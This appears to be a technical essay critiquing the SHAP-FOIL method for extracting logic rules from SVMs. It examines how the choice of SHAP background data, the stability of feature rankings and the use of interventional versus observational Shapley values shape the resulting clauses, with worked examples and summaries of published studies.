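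Since the intervals include all assigned cases, they would also cover any healthy patients assigned to the same support vector, and no numerical literal could exclude those patients. In the worked example, if the healthy patients with heart rates of 128 and 158 belonged to the group, the heart-rate interval would become 112–158. The clause would then cover eight diseased and two healthy patients, and its purity of 0.80 would be too low.

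Assigning only the positives makes more sense, and parts of the paper suggest this. For the two-feature data, Shakerin and Gupta explain the number of clauses by counting the support vectors to which the red points, the class they were learning, were most similar. Their earlier algorithm SHAP-FOLD, which extracts rules from ensembles of decision trees, also starts by looking for patterns among the positive examples.

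The meaning of Θ is ambiguous too. The pseudocode compares Θ with the clause's "accuracy on D", while the discussion of the results refers to purity. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, define the accuracy of a single rule so that it also counts the negatives that the rule leaves uncovered. If a clause covers p of P positives and n of N negatives, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p+(N-n)}{P+N},\qquad \text{purity}=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

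With Θ = 0.85, the two measures can lead to opposite decisions:

| Patients left in D | Patients covered by the clause | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 diseased, 30 healthy | 8 diseased, 1 healthy | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 4 diseased, 30 healthy | 1 diseased, 2 healthy | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The first row is the worked example, which fails on accuracy because the clause misses 22 diseased patients. With equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, a clause with an accuracy of 0.85 must cover at least 70% of the diseased ones, a demanding requirement for one clause among several. Later, when few diseased patients remain, accuracy becomes far too lenient. In the second row, even a clause that covers nobody has an accuracy of 30/34, or 0.88.

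Purity is therefore the more sensible reading, but Fürnkranz and Flach warn that a learner can always raise the proportion of positives by adding conditions until a rule covers just one positive example and no negatives. SHAP-FOIL's intervals limit this narrowing because they never exclude an assigned case, but its yes/no literals don't limit it. The pseudocode also sets no minimum number of cases that a clause must cover.

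It is also unclear which cases SHAP-FOIL removes after it accepts a clause. According to the text, it removes every case the clause covers, which is how Fürnkranz and Flach describe covering algorithms in general. The pseudocode removes a case only if the clause implies its label. Taken literally, this keeps a healthy patient whom a disease clause wrongly covers. Suppose the healthy patient from the worked example stays in D, and a later clause covers that patient and five new diseased patients. The clause's purity is 5/6, or 0.83, which is too low for it to be accepted. Yet accepting it would add no errors, because the rule set already misclassifies the healthy patient.

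Shakerin and Gupta leave unclear how SHAP-FOIL treats the sign of Shapley values, and this is the gap that matters most for explanation. A positive value pushes the output towards disease, and a negative value towards healthy. They write in one place that SHAP-FOIL adds features in order of "magnitude", and in another they refer to the feature with the "highest" Shapley number. If magnitude means absolute value, features that push towards healthy can enter a disease clause.

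Shakerin and Gupta's illustration of SHAP shows how a rule could include a condition that counted against its conclusion. For one patient, the thallium result and the maximum heart rate raise the output from a base value of 0.44 towards disease, while the absence of type 4 chest pain lowers it. They translate that absence into the literal `not chest_pain(X,4)`. If its Shapley value were large enough in absolute terms, the clause could say that a patient has heart disease if the thallium result is 7 and the chest pain is not of type 4. A reader would take the second condition as a sign of disease, although it lowered the SVM's output. The clause would also exclude patients with a thallium result of 7 and type 4 pain, who may be the clearer cases.

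However, including opposing features has some merit. Suppose a support vector's maximum heart rate is slightly high, which counts against disease, but other features outweigh it. A clause with no limit on heart rate would also cover patients whose rate is so high that the SVM classifies them as healthy. An interval on heart rate would exclude at least some of them. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* also selects features by absolute value. SHAP-FOLD, by contrast, gives every feature an importance between 0 and 1, so negative values cannot enter its search.

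The six heart-disease clauses give some indirect evidence. Five of them require type 4 chest pain, which Shakerin and Gupta call a serious indication of a heart condition, and none contains `not chest_pain(X,4)`. We would expect this if SHAP-FOIL used only positive values, or if the largest values happened to be positive. Clause 4 includes an age range, but it doesn't show whether being between 35 and 52 pushed the SVM towards disease or away from it, and the paper doesn't give the Shapley values that would settle this.

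## How does the choice of background data change the rules?

SHAP-FOIL adds literals to a clause in the order of their Shapley values at a support vector. Calculating those values requires the SVM's output when some features, such as a patient's age, are left out, but an SVM needs a value for every feature. SHAP therefore fills in the missing values from a set of background rows. Different rows can change the order of the literals, and so produce a different clause.

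The SVM itself stays fixed. If E is the background data, x is the support vector and S is the set of known features, the value function is

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{z\in E} f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})$$

where (x_S, z_S̄) is a made-up patient with x's values for the features in S and z's values for the rest. Suppose S contains only age and chest pain. SHAP keeps the support vector's age and chest pain, copies everything else from the first background patient, and computes the SVM's output for the mixture. It does the same with every other background patient and averages the outputs. With nothing known, v is the average output over the background, and this is the base value from which the Shapley values start.

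These Shapley values are interventional, because SHAP fills in the absent features without regard to the known ones. Observational Shapley values take the known features into account but have their own difficulties. SHAP's documentation recommends using the whole training set as background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a summary made with k-means, which groups the rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre.

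People often defend Shapley values with a theorem that, for a given value function, they are the only attributions with certain desirable properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several ways of choosing the value function, including one fixed baseline and baselines drawn at random from a distribution. It finds that the results differ so much that the uniqueness argument is no longer convincing.

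### The background that the paper doesn't name

Shakerin and Gupta instead describe SHAP as training a new model on every subset of the features and comparing the predictions of models trained with and without a given feature. An older method, Shapley regression values, works this way, but SHAP doesn't retrain the model. The paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), summarizes the older method before presenting the new one, and Shakerin and Gupta's formula is the one in that summary.

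Shakerin and Gupta are very unlikely to have retrained an SVM for every subset of features. Splitting chest pain into four yes/no features and the thallium result into three already turns the 13 features of the heart-disease data into 18, which would require 262,144 SVMs. One sentence in their paper, about what each row of the SHAP matrix sums to, also matches the SHAP package's documentation word for word, which suggests that they used the package. Retraining would also have suited their purpose badly, because each new SVM would have its own support vectors. Chen and colleagues argue, too, that a collection of separately trained models doesn't really explain the original one.

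Kernel SHAP, the package's estimator for arbitrary models, requires the user to supply a background. Shakerin and Gupta don't name one, so nobody can reproduce their rules exactly from the text, but the paper contains two weak clues. First, the base value in their illustration is 0.44. If that is an average probability of disease, the background probably contained both diseased and healthy patients. Second, the literal `not major_vessels(X,0)` appears in three of the six heart-disease clauses. It comes from a yes/no feature with the value 0. If the background had been all zeros, replacing that value with the background value would have changed nothing, so the feature would have had a Shapley value of exactly zero and ranked behind every feature with any effect. The background was therefore probably not all zeros.

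Reproducing the attributions requires knowing the software version as well as the background data. With 18 features, Kernel SHAP by default evaluates 2,084 of the 262,144 possible feature subsets (2,048 plus two for each feature), then selects which features to keep in the explanation. Up to version 0.47.0, when it evaluated such a small fraction of the subsets, it used a statistical criterion by default to set how many features to keep. Since then, the default has been to keep ten. The same code may therefore rank the features differently after an update.

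### A linear model

The effect of the background is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Replacing feature i changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so all of its marginal contributions are equal. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where μ_i is the mean of feature i in the background. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ and a support vector at (3, 5), where the output is 11.

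| Background mean | Base value | φ₁ | φ₂ | First literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | 6 | 1 | feature 1 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 | feature 2 |

Both rows use the same model and support vector. With the first background, feature 1 matters six times as much as feature 2. With the second, feature 2 matters five times as much as feature 1.

The order of the literals changes the rule only when the clause can stop early. If the clause needs both literals to reach Θ, it contains the same two conditions in either order and covers the same patients. But suppose the literal for feature 1 is 2.4–3.6, the literal for feature 2 is 4.2–5.5, and each is pure enough alone. The first background then gives a clause about feature 1 only, and the second gives a clause about feature 2 only. A patient at (3, 9) satisfies only the first clause, and a patient at (0, 5) satisfies only the second.

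The difference can also spread to later clauses. SHAP-FOIL removes the cases that the first clause covers, so the two runs continue with different cases. This can change which support vector comes next and how wide its intervals are, even though SHAP-FOIL doesn't use Shapley values to assign cases to support vectors.

The background can also flip a Shapley value's sign. If its mean for feature 1 were 4, the Shapley value would be 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, and feature 1 would count against the prediction. Shakerin and Gupta don't specify whether features with negative values can enter a clause. If they can't, the background determines whether feature 1 can be used in one.

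For a yes/no feature with the value 1, the formula becomes β_i(1 − p), where p is the share of background rows that also have a 1. Suppose three quarters of diseased patients and one quarter of healthy patients have type 4 chest pain. Type 4 pain then gets three times as much credit with a background of healthy patients as with a background of diseased patients.

### An RBF kernel and a distant background

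With an RBF kernel, a badly chosen background can remove the ranking altogether. The kernel is a product with one factor for each feature:

$$K(x_i,x)=\prod_{j}\exp\!\bigl(-\gamma\,(x_{ij}-x_j)^2\bigr)$$

A kernel value is near 0 if any one of its factors is near 0. Suppose a background row is far from every support vector in every feature. Copying just one of its values into x puts a near-zero factor into every kernel value in the SVM's sum, so the output moves close to the offset b. Copying more values barely changes it. This means v(S) is about b for every set S that lacks at least one feature, and f(x) when S contains all the features.

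A feature then contributes something only if it comes last, after all the others are known. In a random order, each of the d features comes last with probability 1/d, so

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{f(x)-b}{d}\quad\text{for every feature } i$$

For a support vector with f(x) = 1, an offset of −0.2 and ten features, every feature gets an attribution of 0.12. SHAP-FOIL would still rank the features, but the ranking would come from tiny numerical differences or column order. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar tie for observational Shapley values, which occurs when no other training point shares any feature value with the input.

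A closer background gives a ranking, though not necessarily an informative one. Suppose that nearly all of f(x) − b comes from the support vector's own term, and set that term to 1. With some features absent, the output above b is then the product of their factors. For two features, this gives:

| Factor for feature 1 | Factor for feature 2 | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
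| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.495 | 0.504 |

The feature in which the background row is further away has the smaller factor, so it always gets more credit. At a support vector that alone contributes to the output, the Shapley values therefore just rank the features by their distance from the background row. The ranking can reflect more of what the SVM learned only where several support vectors contribute.

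With many background rows, the interventional Shapley value is the average of the values computed against each row alone. A row that is far from the point being explained in every feature adds the same amount to each feature's value, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If 90 of 100 rows are like this, the other ten determine the ranking, and a new sample of 100 could easily reverse it.

A row from the training set will rarely be far from every support vector in every feature, especially if some features are yes/no, because it then shares their values with many support vectors. A large γ makes this more likely, since the factors fall off faster. A fixed baseline of zeros is riskier because, in unscaled data, it represents a patient with an age, blood pressure and heart rate of 0. If γ is 0.01 and the lowest age among the support vectors is 35, the factor for age is at most 0.000005. Age, blood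 pressure and heart rate would then get equal credit however the SVM used them, and the yes/no features would get credit only in the orders that place them after all three.

The argument doesn't apply to the heart-disease SVM, because its polynomial kernel doesn't decay with distance. With this kernel, a few extreme background patients could dominate the average.

### Which question does each background answer?

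None of the usual backgrounds is simply the correct one, because each compares the support vector with something different. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight ways of representing absent features on five data sets about risk, and none was best on all their measures. Professional fraud analysts and other participants also reviewed cases with the different explanations, and none of the eight made their decisions more accurate. For a rule extractor, the main candidates are:

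| Background | Question | Main risk for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Why does this patient score differently from the average patient? | Many of the mixtures are impossible patients |
| The opposite class | Why does this patient score differently from healthy patients? | Contrasts with other diseased patients don't count |
| Similar patients | Why does this patient score differently from patients much like this one? | Shared features get little credit |
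| Cluster centres | Why does this patient score differently from a few summary patients? | The ranking can differ from the one for all the data |
| One fixed baseline | Why does this patient score differently from this reference patient? | Features that match the reference get no credit |

A fixed baseline takes the least computation but is the most arbitrary option. Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model in which one feature is gender and the baseline is all zeros. If the data code male as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0 because it matches the baseline. If they code male as 1, the same man gets −10 for being male, although the two models make identical predictions. In SHAP-FOIL, a zero baseline would rank every `not` literal last for the same reason.

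Using all the training data avoids picking a reference patient, but it produces mixtures that can't exist. SHAP-FOIL is especially prone to this because it splits categorical features into separate columns before training. Suppose the support vector has type 4 chest pain and a background patient has type 2. If SHAP treats the type 4 column as known and the type 2 column as absent, the mixture has both types at once. In the reverse case it has neither. The training data contains no such patients, but the SVM's outputs for them still go into the average.

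Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, avoid this by giving SHAP the original categorical feature and splitting it into columns inside the model. The whole chest pain value then comes from one patient or the other. In SHAP-FOIL, this would also change the kind of rule it can produce, because a literal would always name the support vector's own category. `not major_vessels(X,0)` would become something narrower, such as "exactly two coloured vessels".

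Impossible mixtures of feature values can change which feature ranks first. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a model to predict loan approvals from data that included both age and life stage (young, middle or older). For a 35-year-old applicant, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with a value of about 0.23. Some of the mixtures used to calculate that value combined age 35 with the life stage "older". When Lee and colleagues allowed only life stages that fit the age, the value for life stage dropped to zero and age ranked first. Both calculations used every background row and every feature subset, so sampling error can't explain the change. A rule extractor that started from these rankings would write a rule about life stage if impossible mixtures were allowed and about age if they weren't.

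Using similar patients as the background makes the mixtures more realistic. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) tests similar backgrounds on neural networks that predict a building's electricity use. Each anomaly was explained using the 100 training points most similar to it instead of 100 random ones. For one anomaly in a home's consumption, the random background ranked the month and other calendar features highest, while the similar background gave more weight to past consumption and the weather. With similar backgrounds, the attributions varied on average about 38% less from one anomaly to the next.

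That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Different anomalies may have different causes, so less variation between them isn't necessarily an improvement. Some of the reduction is also automatic, because in the linear formula, choosing background rows close to x shrinks every difference x_i − μ_i and therefore every Shapley value.

Similar patients could be the worst background for SHAP-FOIL. A clause should state what the cases assigned to a support vector have in common. If those cases all have thallium result 7 and also serve as the background, replacing the thallium result changes nothing, so that feature gets no credit. The top-ranked features would instead be those on which the support vector differs from its group.

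The opposite class seems a better background, since the literals of a disease clause have to exclude healthy patients. With healthy patients as background, the features that most distinguish the support vector from them rank highest. This makes the explanation narrower, because the ranking shows which features separate this patient from healthy ones in the SVM's output, not which features affect that output across patients in general.

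### How much the ranking changes between runs

Someone who has settled on a kind of background, such as random training rows, still has to draw a sample. Hwang and colleagues measured how much the draw matters. They used four data sets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. For each case they ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows, a number that they took from the package's tutorials, while keeping the model fixed. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn rows:

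| Data set | Training rows | Pairs with a different leading feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 42.9% | 49% |
| ACS Income | 36,768 | not reported | 24% |
| German Credit | 790 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 313 | 5.9% | 30% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a data set for predicting late loan payments, the most important feature often differed between two runs. It rarely did on the two small data sets. One likely reason is that two samples of 100 from 313 rows share about 32 rows, whereas two such samples from 36,000 share almost none. However, the top three features on the small data sets changed in more than a quarter of the pairs of runs, slightly more often than on the large income data set.

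The sizes of the attributions hardly changed. Almost no pair of runs differed in overall distance by more than Hwang and colleagues' reference level. But when several features have similar Shapley values, small shifts can reorder them. SHAP-FOIL uses only the order of the features, so it depends on the less stable part of the output.

It also computes that order at points where the order may be less stable, because the SVM's predictions are less certain for its support vectors than for most patients. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, although several models showed the opposite on Give Me Some Credit. Explanations of confident predictions could also vary. The FT-Transformer gave one applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, yet no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

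Using more background rows reduced the disagreement over the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement almost entirely. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks even with all 790 rows, because SHAP could evaluate only 1,024 of the 65,536 feature subsets and picked them at random. The percentages in the table therefore reflect both the choice of background rows and the random choice of subsets, which the experiments don't fully separate.

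Using k-means to choose the background made the five runs agree closely, but on a different answer from the one the full training data gave. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features from a k-means background differed from those for the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with randomly drawn rows. SHAP could evaluate every feature subset on this data set, so the 89% reflects the background itself.

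Replacing the background data with cluster centres can change the attributions, because a nonlinear model's average output over a cluster isn't generally its output at the centre. Suppose an RBF SVM has a support vector at 0 on a single feature, γ is 1, and the background values are −2 and 2. The kernel value at each is e^(−4), or about 0.02, so replacing the feature with either value removes almost the whole term, and the feature gets almost all the credit. A single cluster centre for both values would be 0, where the kernel value is 1, so replacing the feature would change nothing and it would get no credit. A hundred centres would distort the attributions much less than one. The problem doesn't arise in a linear model, because the attributions depend only on the background mean, which weighted centres preserve.

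Hwang and colleagues didn't test any SVMs, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to SHAP-FOIL. The heart-disease data covers only 303 patients, though, so the whole training set can easily serve as the background, which avoids most of this noise. Sampling feature subsets would still add randomness, and it would remain unclear whether the whole training set is the right comparison.

### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

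Someone could also choose the background deliberately to hide a feature. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2022) shows how to reduce the attribution of a sensitive feature, such as gender, without changing the model. Its algorithm computes weights that make some background rows more likely to be drawn than others. It also checks that the biased sample passes a fraud detector, which compares the model's outputs on the sampled rows with those on the full data. The method handles one sensitive feature at a time.

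The linear formula shows why this can work. The credit for being male is β_i(1 − p), where p is the proportion of men in the background, so the credit approaches zero as that proportion rises. The last of the six heart-disease clauses contains the literal `male(X)`. If the background were mostly men, that literal could rank below others and drop out of the clause, even though the SVM still used the patient's sex in the same way. Nothing in the finished rules would show that the background had been changed.

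### What a rule extractor should report

At a minimum, anyone who publishes extracted rules should also publish the background rows, or the procedure and random seed that produced them, along with the software version and settings. They should also state whether SHAP explained the SVM's decision value or a probability. Readers could then reproduce the rules, but they still wouldn't know how much the rules depend on those choices.

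Rerunning the extraction would show them. The SVM and its support vectors stay fixed, and each run draws a new background by sampling the training rows with replacement, computes new Shapley values, and repeats the whole loop. Because SHAP-FOIL builds at most one clause from each support vector, it is easy to match the clauses from different runs. For each support vector, the report can then list how often each literal appeared. An invented report on the first heart-disease clause might look like this:

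| Literal | Runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| thallium result 7 | 50 of 50 |
| type 4 chest pain | 46 of 50 |
| angina during exercise | 19 of 50 |
| at least one coloured vessel | 24 of 50 |

The published clause would contain exercise angina, but the table shows that its inclusion depends largely on which background sample was drawn, and that another literal appears slightly more often. For numerical literals, the report should also give the range of the endpoints, since an interval can change when earlier clauses have removed different cases.

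Hwang and colleagues propose a similar report for individual predictions, which lists how often each feature reached the top three. They call a feature stable if it did so in at least four of five runs, a cutoff they offer only as an illustration. The typical applicant in the German data had three stable features, and the applicant with the 94% prediction had none.

Resampling covers only one kind of background at a time. A k-means background could give every literal a nearly perfect score and still lead to different rules than the full training data would. The resampling is therefore worth repeating with at least one other kind of background, such as healthy patients only. If exercise angina appears in nearly every run with one background and hardly ever with the other, the clause should be reported together with the comparison it explains.

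## Do the attributions describe the model or the correlations in the data?

Whichever background rows SHAP uses, it replaces some of a patient's values with values from those rows without checking that they fit the ones it keeps. A 75-year-old can end up with a maximum heart rate of 195. The alternative is to use only replacement values found in people of that age. This can change which features get credit, and even give credit to features the model doesn't use.

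The two approaches correspond to two value functions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here x is the patient being explained and X is a randomly chosen patient. The interventional version, on the left, averages over all patients' values for the absent features, while the observational version averages only over patients who share the known values. Many papers call them "marginal" and "conditional". The two are equal when the features are independent, because the known values then give no information about the absent ones.

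### Credit for an unused feature

For example, the model f = x₁ ignores a second feature, x₂. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The prediction to explain is for a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Patients with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, so knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output even though the model doesn't use x₂. The observational Shapley value of x₂ is ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x₁. The interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

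The feature the model uses, x₁, still ranks first at (1, 1), but not for a patient at (1, 1.5), where the observational values are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂. SHAP-FOIL would then start its clause with a literal on x₂, and if that literal were pure enough, the clause would name only a feature the model doesn't use. The clause could still do well on the training data, since most patients with a high x₂ also have a high x₁. But it would also cover a patient at (−1, 1.5), for whom the model's output is −1.

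Shakerin and Gupta describe retraining the model on every subset of features, which has the same effect. If the label is x₁ plus noise, a least-squares model trained on x₂ alone predicts 0.8x₂, which gives the attributions 0.6 and 0.4 again. The SHAP package, which they probably used, would give 1 and 0. Their formula and their likely software can therefore produce different clauses from the same model.

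### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi express the objection to such credit as a requirement called the dummy axiom. If changing a feature's value never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are, the feature is a dummy and must get an attribution of zero. Interventional values always satisfy the axiom, while observational values can violate it.

This does not contradict the theorem behind Shapley values. The theorem has a similar condition, but it applies to the value function v, not the model f. In the example, v rises from 0 to 0.8 when x₂ becomes known, so x₂ is a dummy in f but not in v.

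Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The observational Shapley values were also nonzero for the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model uses a patient's sex.

An SVM with an RBF or polynomial kernel rarely has an exact dummy (a feature with no effect on the output), because these kernels use every feature. The more realistic danger is that a feature with little effect on the output may rank high because it is correlated with one that matters.

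Features that the model does use can get attributions with the wrong sign. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x + y and the data has three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The observational Shapley value of y is about −8 at (1, 1) and about +16 at (1, 0), although a higher y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so y = 0 implies a high x. A rule extractor that kept only positive values could therefore produce "y is 0" as a condition for a high score.

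In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend interventional values with a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Entering a different age doesn't change the number in the heart-rate field, so the expected output after setting some inputs is the interventional v, however the patient's real features affect one another. They also point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function and used the interventional one only as an approximation. They consider that approximation correct and attempts to "improve" it mistaken.

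Their experiments add little to this argument. Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of values with the "true" attributions of linear models, for which they used β_i(x_i − μ_i). That is the formula for the interventional value, so the interventional values had to match the "true" attributions, apart from estimation error.

### Impossible patients

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's outputs for impossible patients, such as those with two types of chest pain or none. These outputs can determine which literal comes first. In the earlier example, a support vector has type 4 pain and a background patient has type 2. Here we assume that all their other features are the same. The outputs below are invented.

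| Columns taken from the support vector | Chest pain in the mixture | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | type 2 | 0 |
| type 4 column only | types 2 and 4 | 0.2 |
| type 2 column only | no type at all | 0.8 |
| both | type 4 | 1 |

The type 4 column has an attribution of ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.2, and the type 2 column has 0.8. SHAP-FOIL would therefore add `not chest_pain(X,2)` before `chest_pain(X,4)`. Swapping the model's outputs for the two impossible patients would swap the attributions and put `chest_pain(X,4)` first, even though the outputs for all real patients would be unchanged. This happens because each marginal contribution here compares a possible patient with an impossible one.

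Observational values avoid these mixtures, but they credit columns that the model doesn't read. Suppose the four types are equally common and the model reads only the type 4 column, outputting 1 for type 4 and 0 otherwise. For a type 4 patient, that column gets about 0.48 and each of the other three gets 0.09, because ruling out another type makes type 4 more likely.

Lee and colleagues allow only life stages that fit a loan applicant's age, and they face the same trade-off. In their linear example, where one feature determines another, half of the determined feature's credit moves to the feature that determines it. If a model used only life stage, age would therefore get half the credit, which violates the dummy axiom.

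Treating the four chest pain columns as a single feature, as Hwang and colleagues do with categorical features, avoids the problem without crediting unused features. It doesn't help with combinations such as an old patient with a very high heart rate, because age and heart rate are separate measurements.

How much impossible patients matter depends on how the rules are used. The SVM's outputs for these patients are facts about the SVM, and someone checking how it handles data-entry errors would want to know them. But a clause about real patients shouldn't depend on outputs for impossible ones.

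### Three tests of the two approaches

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither value function is right in general. They tried both on three tasks, all with linear models.

The first was to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit, but observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model, and the importance of the other features fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model, observational values could show that other features still stand in for it. They add that a simple correlation analysis could show this too.

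The second task was about loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking.

The test's setup largely guaranteed this result. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the output by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's interventional value, so no order lowers the output faster than going from the largest interventional value to the smallest. The test does show that the observational ranking is a bad guide to changing the model's output. It doesn't show that real applicants could change one feature and leave the rest alone.

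The third task was to find real causes. The researchers took gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. When they ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, the observational ranking contained more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list.

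This is probably because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Observational values give some credit back to the dropped genes, but also to correlated genes that do nothing. A high rank is therefore a reason to test a gene but doesn't prove that it is a cause.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit most explanations of a model, including the applicant's case. Observational values, which are "true to the data", suit scientific discovery, where the particular model doesn't matter.

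They also found another way to be true to the data, which was to fit an Elastic Net instead of a Lasso. The Elastic Net's penalty spreads weight over correlated features, and interventional values recovered more of the true genes with it than with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational values took six hours.

This second option is relevant to SHAP-FOIL because a linear SVM spreads weight in a similar way, through its penalty of ½‖w‖². If two identical columns need a combined weight of 2, putting it all on one gives a penalty of 2 and splitting it equally gives a penalty of 1, so the SVM splits it. The interventional values are then correctly split between both columns, because the SVM's output depends on both.

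### Using causal knowledge

Observational values treat every correlation alike, whatever produced it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use causal knowledge about the features instead. Their value function is the expected output if someone could set the known features in the real world and let the effects on the other features play out. Applied to the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), with the same correlation of 0.8, it gives:

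| Source of the correlation | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| a third factor causes both | 1 | 0 |
| each affects the other | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The unused feature gets credit only if changing it would change x₁. A variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. In the first row, it would give 0.8 to x₂ and 0.2 to x₁. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric values to gene data. It also notes that using them makes no difference if the value function treats the features as independent, as the interventional one does.

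Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model of bike rentals in Washington. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for an October day and 6,200 for a December day, both at about 13 °C. Interventional values were almost identical for the two days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values also attributed them partly to the season, which reflects that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

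The drawback is that the user has to supply at least a partial causal order and say whether the remaining correlations come from a common cause or from mutual effects. For the heart-disease data, it is easy to put age and sex before the test results. Exercise angina and ST depression are harder to order, but the disease is a plausible common cause of both. In that case, neither should get credit for the other's effect on the SVM. A wrong causal assumption could put the wrong feature into a clause, and readers couldn't detect the error from the clause alone.

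### Estimation and defaults

Observational values are also hard to compute, because the distribution of the absent features given the known ones is usually unknown. Few of the 303 heart patients share both the same age and the same maximum heart rate, so there are almost no patients to average over. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten features tie. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how near a match had to be.

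*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr and xplainfi, two packages for observational Shapley values, don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for the feature importances they return. If a rule extractor used these packages to order its literals, it would be hard to tell real differences in importance from estimation error.

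Papers disagree about which version is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional one the most common. Readers therefore can't tell from "We used Shapley values" which version was used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist for this reason, and describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods.

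*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates attributions from the data and the model's predictions, without querying the model. Such attributions can only aim to be true to the data, so rules built from them would be weak evidence about which features the model uses.

The choice also affects readers' confidence. In a study of fraud analysts and other reviewers by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, observational values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, but did not improve accuracy. Ordinary interventional values raised the odds by 11%, which was within the margin of error. The study tested bar charts with short text explanations, not rules, but if rules have the same effect, a clause built from observational values could be more persuasive without being more useful.

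### What a literal means

The last of the six heart-disease clauses contains the literal `male(X)`. If its attribution put it there, its meaning depends on the value function:

| Value function | Meaning of `male(X)` in the clause |
|---|---|
| Interventional | Changing only the sex column changes the SVM's output |
| Observational | Knowing that the patient is male changes the output we would expect, perhaps only through correlated features |
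| Causal | Being male affects the output, directly or through other features, if the assumed causal order is right |

Shakerin and Gupta want to explain the SVM, so interventional values suit them better, preferably with each categorical feature treated as a single feature. Someone studying heart disease might prefer observational values, but would then have to treat each literal as a lead to follow up.

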